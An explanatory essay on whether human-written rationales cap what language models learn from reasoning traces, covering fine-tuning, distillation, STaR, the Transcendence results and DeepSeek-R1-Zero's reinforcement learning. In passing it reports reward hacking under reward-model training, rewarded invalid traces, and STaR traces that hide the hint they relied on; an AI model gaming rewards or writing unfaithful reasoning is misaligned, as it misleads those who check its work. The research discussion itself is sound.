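# Human-written rationales as a limit on what models learn from reasoning traces

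## What is a human-written rationale, and how do models learn from reasoning traces?

A rationale is a written explanation of how to get from a problem to its answer. Since the late 2010s, researchers have paid people to write thousands of rationales and have trained language models on them. (A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word.) They hoped that models that learned to write out their reasoning would get more answers right, and that people could read the reasoning to see where an answer came from. Newer training methods let a model develop its own way of reasoning with few or no human examples, which raises the question of whether human rationales limit the models that imitate them.

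*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) uses "rationale" and "explanation" interchangeably, and many papers use both words for text that a model wrote. It is clearer to keep *rationale* for text written by a person and to call the text between a question and its answer a *reasoning trace*, regardless of who or what wrote it. A *chain of thought* is a reasoning trace that a language model writes before it gives its answer.

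### One problem, written out three ways

GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths questions, includes this one: "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber." The solver has to give the total number of bolts. The bare answer is 3. A person explaining it might write that half of 2 is 1, so the robe takes 1 bolt of white fiber, and 2 + 1 = 3.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) includes what DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the same problem. R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, is a reasoning model, which means its training encourages long chains of thought. Its trace is about 400 words long. R1 restates the problem, halves the 2, adds, and reaches 3 about halfway through. In the second half, it checks three times whether "half that much" could refer to anything but the blue fiber, and returns to 3 each time. Marjanović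 and colleagues call this rechecking of settled points *rumination*.

The arithmetic is the same in both explanations. But the person's is a finished solution with any hesitation edited out, while R1's looks more like a transcript of someone working through the problem, though it may not show how R1 actually reached its answer.

### Three ways to train on traces

*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training in which a model learns to predict given example texts token by token. Developers gather examples, each made up of a question $q$, a rationale and an answer. They join the rationale and the answer into one string of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that this string becomes more probable. The quantity that training drives down, the loss, is the negative log-probability of the example text:

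$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the token the person wrote next, given the question and the person's text so far. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, write the same objective as a log-likelihood to maximise.

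The formula has no term for correctness. If the example reads "half of 2 is 1" and the model gives a higher probability to "2 / 2 = 1", the loss goes up, although both are correct. If the example contains a wrong step, the model is trained to reproduce that too.

*Distillation* applies the same loss to text from another model, usually a stronger one. For *Learning to Reason* (2025), researchers took 300,000 maths problems that came with responses by DeepSeek-R1 and had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answer the same problems. They kept the 242,000 problems on which both models' answers matched the known solution, with two traces for each. R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and those of gpt-oss about 3,500, so a student model copying R1 would have more than four times as much text to imitate for the same answers.

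*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* needs no example traces, only questions with known answers. The model writes several responses to each question (16 in the experiments of Pang and colleagues). A program extracts the final answer from each response and gives a reward if it matches the known answer. Training then updates the model's parameters to make the rewarded responses more likely. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that prominent published recipes score the answer but not the individual steps. Such training encourages whatever text tends to precede correct answers, whether or not it is a proper derivation.

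In practice, developers mix these methods. According to Marjanović and colleagues, DeepSeek began R1's training with traces from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained by reinforcement learning alone. Annotators corrected some of these traces by hand. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on these and other traces, applied more reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples. It then fine-tuned the original base model on those examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 is therefore weak evidence of what models do without human influence, since its use of "wait" and "alternatively" may come as much from the choice of data as from trial and error.

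### From explanation datasets to models that write their own traces

An early large collection of rationales covers natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had 6,325 crowd workers explain the labels in an existing dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker explained the contradiction by writing that holding a stick implies using one's hands. The researchers graded 1,000 explanations themselves and estimated an error rate of 9.62%.

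Adding explanations did not improve accuracy. A network that chose a label and then explained it scored 83.96%, against 84.01% for the same network without explanations. Camburu and colleagues also tried the reverse order, in which one network wrote an explanation and another chose the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.59%, but the explanations improved. Among the test cases that the networks had labeled correctly and the researchers checked by hand, the share with correct explanations rose from about 35% to 50%. These were small networks of a kind no longer used, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

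Some of the human text was also bad. Sun and colleagues judged that 88% of 1,221 rationales from CoS-E, a collection for multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, added no background knowledge. For a question about why a person would like a large house, the rationale was "This word is most relevant". Raters found useful knowledge in about 86% of a sample of 120 rationales from ECQA, a later and more careful collection for the same questions, compared with 30% for CoS-E. When training on human rationales gives poor results, careless rationales are a possible cause, separate from any limit in human reasoning.

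*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 math word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. The people who wrote the problems also wrote the solutions, and the researchers told them to explain as much of their work as possible in their own style. In one problem, Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The solution multiplies to get 8 dozen, converts that to 96 cookies and divides by 16 to get 6 each. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems after fine-tuning on the written solutions, but only 5.2% after fine-tuning on the answers alone.

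*Chain-of-thought prompting* removed the training step. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before the question, and the model continued in the same way. One question concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it subtracted, added and answered 9. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM beat the previous best result on GSM8K with eight worked examples. To check whether the extra length alone explained the gain, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots instead of reasoning, and this did about as well as no reasoning. The method helped only models of around 100 billion parameters or more, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical working.

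If a model can write passable traces after seeing eight or ten, those traces can themselves become training data. This is the idea of the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built on GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters. The loop is short:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it write a trace and an answer for every question in a training set.
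2. Keep only the traces whose answer matches the known one.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the traces that remain.
4. Go back to the first step with the improved model, until accuracy stops rising.

The loop stalls when the remaining questions are all too hard for the model, because a failed question yields nothing to train on. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this with a step they call *rationalization*. For each question the model got wrong, they marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked for a trace leading to it. If the trace ended in that answer, they added it to the training data with the hint removed, as though the model had reached the answer without help.

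On CommonsenseQA, a five-way multiple-choice test, the full method reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone and 73.0% for a GPT-3 thirty times its size. Without rationalization, the score was almost four points lower. The gains were smaller on GSM8K, where the method scored 10.7% with rationalization and 10.1% without, compared with 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers alone. Filtering by answer also has an obvious weakness on a five-way test, since a guess passes one time in five regardless of the reasoning.

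Zelikman and colleagues also had crowd workers rank traces, and the workers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's traces to the human-written ones. But the human-written ones came from CoS-E, the collection that Sun and colleagues found thin, and Zelikman and colleagues did not interpret the result as evidence of human-level explanation.

STaR already resembles reinforcement learning. It keeps a trace when the answer is right and drops it otherwise, which amounts to a reward of 1 or 0. Zelikman and colleagues describe their loop as an approximation to reinforcement learning.

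### What a "limit" could be

The claim that human rationales limit a model may be about the accuracy it reaches. In the strict sense, a *ceiling* is a level of accuracy that a training method cannot exceed, however much more data of the same kind is added. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) comes close to asserting a ceiling when it says that training on people's annotations offers no clear path to problems harder than the annotators can solve. A single low score, such as the 20.6% on GSM8K, is not evidence of a ceiling, because it shows only the accuracy one model reached after training on about 7,500 solutions.

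The claim may instead be about which problems a model can solve at all, given enough attempts. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Pass@k can fall while ordinary accuracy rises. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same solutions for 100 passes through the data, the share of problems solved with one guess rose almost throughout, but the share solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply.

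Needing more examples makes training more expensive, but it doesn't limit what a model can eventually learn. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, would need at least a hundred times more training data to solve 80% of GSM8K, which would be very expensive to collect. The number of examples needed also varies a great deal by task. Pang and colleagues used a tenth as many human rationales with almost no loss in performance on a task with a fixed procedure, deciding whether two figures in a company report state the same fact. They don't claim the same for mathematics in general, where each problem may need a different approach.

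*Token efficiency* is how few reasoning tokens a model writes to reach a given accuracy. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview produced 13 solutions in 901 tokens when asked for 2 plus 3, although the first solution was already correct and took only 39. On GSM8K, the paper reports 96.4% accuracy for R1 at about 1,056 tokens per answer, and 95.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a conventional model, at 317. The accuracy gap was larger on MATH500, a set of competition problems, where R1 scored 96.4% with 2,704 tokens per answer and the conventional model scored 86.8% with 593. A model could thus be less accurate than another but more token-efficient, so an argument about limits has to specify whether it concerns accuracy or token efficiency.

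The choice of test problems also matters. A test is *out of distribution* when its problems differ from the training examples in a stated way. For instance, Puduppully and colleagues train on problems with up to 15 operations and test on problems with 20 to 23.

Some models also depart from the expected method. *Step skipping* means reaching a correct answer while omitting steps that the full solution includes. A *shortcut* bypasses the expected method altogether, and it may be sound or may only happen to work on the cases tested. In one STaR trace, the model took an apparently sound shortcut, ignoring redundant information and solving a seven-step GSM8K problem in one step. On the data behind e-SNLI, a network given only the second sentence of each pair still labels 67% of the pairs correctly by an unsound shortcut, because words such as "nobody" appear mostly in contradictions.

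### Valid, faithful, legible

*Trace validity* is whether a trace correctly derives the answer from the problem as stated. Puduppully and colleagues use computer-generated problems in which a program can check every step. In one, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), and the question is how many organs a marsh contains. The solver should add glands to ilea. A trace that added manatees to ilea would be invalid, even though it would get the same sum, since both numbers are 21, and reach the correct final answer.

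*Faithfulness* is whether a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. STaR's rationalization step shows how a trace can be valid without being faithful. After the model gets a question wrong, it is given the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and writes an argument for that answer. The argument may be valid, but it leaves out the hint, even though the model got the question wrong without it.

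*Legibility* is how easily a person can follow a trace, whether or not it is valid or faithful. DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved hard problems with traces that switched between languages and were hard to read. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language. R1's trace for the robe problem is valid and easy to follow, though tedious. Whether the second half of that trace helped produce the answer, 3, is a question about faithfulness. Answering it requires an experiment on the model, because reading the text more closely isn't enough.

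## Why would human explanations set a ceiling, and when can an imitator pass its teachers?

The argument for a ceiling is that fine-tuning pulls a model towards the distribution of explanations people write, which includes their errors, habits and omissions, so the model ends up reasoning no better than its teachers.

The pull towards human text comes from the loss. Let $h(y \mid q)$ be the probability that an annotator picked at random answers question $q$ with the text $y$. Given unlimited examples, the average loss on that question is

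$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim h}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid q)\right] = H(h) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(h)$ measures how much the annotators' text varies, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the annotators', and is zero only when the two are identical. If 30% of annotators make a particular mistake on a question, a model with the lowest possible loss makes that mistake 30% of the time.

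Real fine-tuning stops short of that point because the examples are limited and the model has already learned from much other text, but it still moves the model toward it. A model that starts out better than the annotators at some kind of problem may therefore get worse by copying them.

Human explanations contain errors, as those in e-SNLI did. Habits and omissions are harder to count. A person may use algebra where a drawing would be quicker, and people leave out steps they find obvious.

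### Where the claim comes from

The claim that human examples can limit what a model learns is older than today's reasoning models. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it. They had built AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. For the ceiling, they cited a 1984 book on expert systems, which are programs built from rules that specialists supply, so the citation is weak support for a claim about neural networks.

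The AlphaGo Zero team trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training.

Another of their programs, AlphaGo Master, is evidence against a strict ceiling. It started by learning from human games, then improved through self-play, and in January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero was stronger still. It had an Elo rating of 5,185 to Master's 4,858, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, and it beat Master 89–11 in a match. But Master also relied on board features that engineers had designed by hand, so the human games may not explain why it lost. Starting from human play did not keep Master at a human level, so if there is a ceiling, it applies to systems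 that only imitate.

Zelikman and colleagues made a similar case about language models in *Quiet-STaR*, which describes a way for a model to practise reasoning on ordinary web text. They object that human traces are expensive, differ from what the model would have written itself, and offer no clear path to solving problems beyond the annotators' ability. They raise these points while reviewing earlier work and do not test them, nor do they claim that no such path exists.

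*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) makes the strongest claim for a ceiling, saying that models made to replicate human thinking are "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars", which keeps them from exploring better, less human-like ways to reason. It cites nothing for this. The next paragraph of the paper calls it a hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns "may limit model exploration", and gives this as a reason for skipping supervised fine-tuning when training DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero's high scores in maths and coding show that a model can do without that stage, but they don't show that models that go through it are capped. To test that, researchers would have to keep adding human traces and see whether accuracy levels off.

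David Silver, first author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, question the use of human language for reasoning at all in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). A language model can in principle carry out any computation by writing tokens and reading them back, but they think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for this. They expect more efficient ones to exist, such as symbolic or continuous computations. Their argument concerns efficiency at least as much as accuracy, since a model that reasons in English might reach the same answers but need more text to do so.

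Their example is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in a formal language and, in their view, works quite differently from human mathematicians. It also started from human work, learning from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people before generating 100 million more through trial and error with a proof-checking system.

Silver and Sutton also worry that an imitator inherits its teachers' false assumptions. They suggest that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. They argue that people moved past each way of thinking only by testing ideas against the world. But the Newtonian example weakens their point, because Newton's laws, though imperfect, work so well that engineers still use them for most mechanical problems.

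Silver and Sutton's "impenetrable ceiling" is a limit set by human judges rather than human examples. If a rater scores a strategy before anyone has tried it and underestimates it, the low score steers the model away from it during training. A model could run into this limit even if it learned entirely from its own traces.

### What a perfect imitator scores

None of these passages proves that imitation has a ceiling, but *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of that claim and then shows how an imitator can exceed the ceiling. The paper uses "transcendence" to mean that a model scores higher than the best of the experts it learned from.

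Suppose that $k$ experts are equally likely to have answered any given question. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of expert $i$'s answers, $\bar f$ the average of all these distributions, and $R$ the expected score. A perfect imitator reproduces $\bar f$, and its score is

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the imitator can at best match the top expert, and only if all the experts are equally good.

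The proof assumes that the model picks answers at random in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. Developers can change this with a setting called *temperature*, usually written $T$. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour answers that were already likely, and as the temperature approaches 0, the model almost always gives the most likely one. This works like a vote, because the most likely answer is the one with the most support among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the most likely answer beats the best expert.

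For example, suppose three annotators answer a set of two-option questions. Each gets a different third of the questions wrong, so each scores 67%, and on every question two annotators are right and one is wrong. A perfect imitator therefore gives the correct option a probability of 2/3, and at temperature 1 it also scores 67%. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities are squared to 4/9 and 1/9 and rescaled to 80% and 20%, so it scores 80%. If it always picks the most likely answer, it scores 100%.

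If all three annotators are wrong on the same third of the questions, the imitator never answers those questions correctly, whatever the temperature. In an intermediate case, each annotator has an independent one-in-three chance of being wrong on each question.

| Where the three annotators go wrong | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On different thirds | 67% | 80% | 100% |
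| Independently of one another | 67% | 70% | 74% |
| On the same third | 67% | 67% | 67% |

With more annotators, the 74% would rise towards 100%, because a majority would less and less often be wrong by chance. (Zhang and colleagues define temperature slightly differently, in a way that would give 66% instead of 80% for the first row. Both definitions agree as the temperature approaches 0, which is what the theorem depends on.)

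A vote can also lower accuracy. On a question where two of the three annotators share a mistake, the imitator is right a third of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0. Nor can a vote correct a mistake that everyone shares, such as the belief in spirits in Silver and Sutton's example.

Voting on rationales is also harder than voting on single answers. Two sound rationales rarely match word for word, and a language model applies temperature to one token at a time, so the vote is only on the next token. The most common continuation may not belong to the soundest argument. One way around this is to sample many complete traces and vote on their final answers, a method called *self-consistency*. DeepSeek used it to raise R1-Zero's scores.

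### Learning chess from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained small neural networks of about 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free online chess site. Each network learned only from players rated up to a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks received each game as a line of text and learned to predict the next character. They were never given a board or the rules, and their training did not reward winning.

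Zhang and colleagues then rated the networks by having them play the chess program Stockfish at three difficulty levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither was rated higher than the best players in its training data.

The proposed explanation is that weak players often play reasonably well until they make a serious mistake, and different players make different mistakes, so averaging over many players favors the good moves. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, though the gain was over five percentage points in some positions. The network also picked Stockfish's top move about 30% of the time, up from 23%.

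The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data lacked diversity. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random errors, they suggest, but random errors don't explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. The moves of players up to 1500 did vary less than those of the weaker groups in positions that occurred often enough to compare.

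That fits the theory but doesn't prove it. The measure captures how much the moves vary, not whether players' mistakes are independent. A small network that never sees the board may also be unable to play much above 1500, whatever games it learns from, and an experiment with three rating limits cannot separate the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' scores on a reading-comprehension test. On that test, they compared each model only with itself at other temperatures, so the result does not show a model passing its human teachers. They say that their method removes errors and that they have no evidence that it produces new abstract reasoning or solutions that a human expert could not devise.

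### Teachers who know different things

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, an overlapping team (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied other ways a model can pass its teachers. They invented a world of fictional people and places, linked by facts such as people's occupations. They simulated experts who each held some true beliefs and some false ones about this world, had them write short paragraphs, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on those paragraphs.

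The first experiment reproduced the voting result in this new setting. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right when it always gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. Voting can work here even though most experts are wrong about any given fact, because their wrong answers are spread over many alternatives, while the experts who know the fact all give the same answer.

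Abreu and colleagues point out that people often share misconceptions, so a vote is not always reliable. A model can still do better than any one teacher if people mostly write about what they know, which Abreu and colleagues call *skill selection*. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 50% of chemistry questions correctly, and a chemist does the reverse. Both score 70% on a test with equal numbers of legal and chemistry questions. If each wrote 90% of the training text on their own subject, a model that imitates the text perfectly scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% on both subjects.

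This works even at temperature 1, because it does not assume that every expert is equally likely to have answered every question. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, such an imitator can outperform both only if the expert who is more likely to write about a question also tends to be the better one on it. In their simulations, a model trained on enough experts could reach high accuracy even when each expert knew a small fraction of the facts, as long as the experts kept closely to their own areas.

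Another approach is to work out which annotators are reliable. *REALM* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that does this without quality ratings, using only a record of who wrote each example. It treats each annotator's output as a mixture of the best prediction and a random guess, and estimates the proportions during training. This should help when some annotators are careless, but less when annotators share a misconception, because a mistake that everyone makes does not look like a random guess.

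*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) also assumes that teachers, whether people or other models, sometimes make mistakes. It argues for *on-policy distillation* over plain copying. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and learns from the teacher's feedback on it.

A model might pass its teachers most directly by combining what different teachers know. One expert might know which company a person founded, and another which country the company is based in. Neither can say which country the founder's company is in, but a model that has learned both facts might. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill generalization* and argue that it can happen when learning the separate facts and how to join them is simpler for the model than memorising every combination. They report that their experiments support the conditions they set out.

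If reasoning methods combine in the same way, a model could use one annotator's algebra and another's geometry to solve a problem that neither annotator could solve alone. That would answer Zelikman and colleagues' worry about problems beyond the annotators, at least in some cases. However, joining two methods in a proof is much harder than joining two facts from an artificial world, and someone must still have supplied each method.

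### Choosing answers with a checker

Unlike a vote, a checker can find a correct answer that only a minority of attempts give. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the other 80%. Given enough attempts, a vote would pick the wrong answer nearly every time. With a perfect checker and ten independent attempts, the chance of finding a correct answer is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Accuracy with a perfect checker therefore equals pass@k, though the model has to generate more attempts.

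Developers can also train a model on its attempts that pass, as STaR does. The model then imitates a selection of its own work that is better than its average. Zelikman and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues showed in 2022 that this kind of loop still works when the majority answer replaces the known one, although it reaches a lower final accuracy. One would expect the lower accuracy from the annotator example, since a majority answer repeats any mistakes the attempts share.

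A checker can only choose from what the model produces. If all three annotators err on the same third of the questions, a perfect imitator never produces the correct option there, and the checker has nothing to accept. Real models imitate imperfectly and give some probability to text that nobody wrote, so a checker can still help if they produce good new methods often enough for the checker to find them.

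### Why Go is an easier case

AlphaGo Zero had a better way to check its results than most reasoning tasks allow. Silver and colleagues gave it the complete rules of Go, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games. During training, they replaced the usual human scoring rules, which can leave the result unclear when a game stops early. Every game then ended in a clear win or loss that took almost no computation to determine, and the program played 4.9 million games in its first three-day run.

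Every game of Go also has a winner, even when both sides play at random. AlphaGo Zero could therefore learn from its first games. A language model that wrote random tokens would almost never solve a maths problem, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. DeepSeek started R1-Zero from a base model trained on a vast amount of text, much of it written by people, so R1-Zero, unlike AlphaGo Zero, was not free of human influence.

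Self-play also gave AlphaGo Zero an endless supply of new positions and an opponent of its own strength. In maths, someone has to find new problems at the right level of difficulty and know their answers.

Maths and programming are still relatively close to Go. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a program can check a final answer in maths and can check code by running it on test cases. For more general requests, DeepSeek used reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two responses a judge would prefer. For helpfulness, the judge was another of DeepSeek's language models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that longer training on rewards from these models could lead to *reward hacking*, where a model learns to get high scores without doing the task better. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning.

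Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the methods that worked in games did not carry over to open-ended problems, where success is harder to define. They propose rewards based on measured results, such as exam marks for a language tutor or heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. These rewards would not rely on a rater's guess about what will work, but they are slower and less exact than the result of a Go game. An exam mark may arrive months after a lesson and depends on much more than how well the tutor explained one point of grammar. For an interpretation of a poem or a legal argument about a new kind of case, the only thing to measure may be what informed people think of it.

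## What changes when a model learns to reason without human examples?

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without any worked examples after its initial training on general text. The model's accuracy on a maths competition rose about fivefold, and its reasoning traces grew much longer. Researchers still dispute whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. DeepSeek did not train a comparable model on human rationales, so the experiment can't show how much they would have limited R1-Zero.

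### The R1-Zero experiment

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model had learned to predict the next token across 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek then trained it with reinforcement learning, skipping the usual supervised fine-tuning.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a short template required the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The template included no advice on how to reason because DeepSeek wanted to see what the model would develop by itself. The model received equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for using the tags properly.

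Training ran for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long until step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit. Accuracy and average response length both jumped at that point.

During training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved sharply on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Its average accuracy with one attempt per problem (pass@1) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and self-consistency voting raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both scores were well above the average for human competitors. On MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy at the hardest of five levels rose from about 55% to 90%.

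Solutions to the AIME problems could have been in the pretraining text, which runs to July 2024. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten consecutive words with a test question, but acknowledges this would miss paraphrases. The model's successor, R1, solved 75% of the problems it attempted from the 2025 competition, held after R1 was trained, so leaked solutions probably don't explain most of the improvement.

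### How rewards become a training signal

DeepSeek used a method called *group relative policy optimization*, which compares each response with the other responses to the same question. Leaving the format reward aside, let $r_i$ be 1 if response $i$ has the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The response's *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

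where std is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one response is correct, it gets about +3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. The advantage applies to the whole response, including any wrong steps.

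If all 16 responses are wrong, or all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call such a set of responses a *zero-advantage group*. They point out that the hardest problems, which a model would need to learn from to extend its range, are the most likely to produce these groups.

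If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success only about 15% of the time. If it solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts, that falls to 1.6%. This makes hard problems difficult to learn from directly, and STaR stalled on hard questions for the same reason. But a model can still get better at a problem it always fails, because training on other problems changes the same parameters.

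A model therefore has to be fairly good before this method can improve it. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on AIME. Their responses became repetitive as they got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. DeepSeek later got good results from Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, so size isn't the only thing that matters.

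### Longer traces and the word "wait"

R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, reaching hundreds or thousands of tokens per problem. It began to check its work, go back over earlier steps and try other approaches. In one trace, an intermediate version of the model is solving an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides twice, then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation.

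DeepSeek counted how often ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", appeared during training, and found that their frequency rose to five to seven times its starting level. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

These counts are weaker evidence of a new way of reasoning than they may seem. A longer response contains more of almost any word, so some of the increase may only reflect length. The surge in "wait" also came around when DeepSeek doubled the length limit, so it is hard to tell how much the model's own development contributed.

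### The human influence that remained

Human text still influenced R1-Zero through pretraining on web pages and e-books, which contained a lot of maths and code. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this data included a significant amount of written reasoning, and suggests that this is why the base model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

Some of that reasoning came from other models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add model-written text, but it found web pages containing many answers by OpenAI's models. To test whether a model must first see a reasoning model's traces, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. The trained version scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the standard instruction-tuned version.

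So a model can learn to reason this way without having seen a reasoning model's traces. But the comparison doesn't show how much human rationales limit what a model learns, because the two versions differ in more than the source of their traces. To measure that, researchers could take two copies of a base model and fine-tune one on human solutions to a set of questions. They would then give both copies the same reinforcement learning on those questions and compare the results.

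According to *DeepSeek-R1*, people's solutions often leave out reflection and checking, which is a reason to expect the fine-tuned copy to do worse. A copy trained on them might rarely check its work, and reinforcement learning can reward checking only if the model sometimes does it. This remains a hypothesis until someone runs the comparison.

### Who wrote the examples for R1?

DeepSeek began R1's training with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of traces adapted from R1-Zero's. It describes these examples as showing a "human-aligned" thinking process. According to the paper's supplement, DeepSeek made them in several steps:

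1. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each question, and DeepSeek kept the readable ones with correct answers.
2. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a more natural, conversational style.
3. A language model rewrote more traces in the same style, using the annotators' versions as examples.
4. People checked the results.

DeepSeek also had DeepSeek-V3, its conventional chat model, tidy the traces and translate any that mixed languages. The reasoning therefore came mostly from R1-Zero, while people and DeepSeek-V3 shaped its style. DeepSeek says it did this mainly to improve the product, since users find first-person reasoning more engaging. It also says R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors".

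R1 then went through the further rounds of training described earlier. The table compares R1-Zero with the base model fine-tuned only on the starting examples, and with the finished R1.

| Test | R1-Zero | After the starting examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese maths olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
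| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 65.9% |
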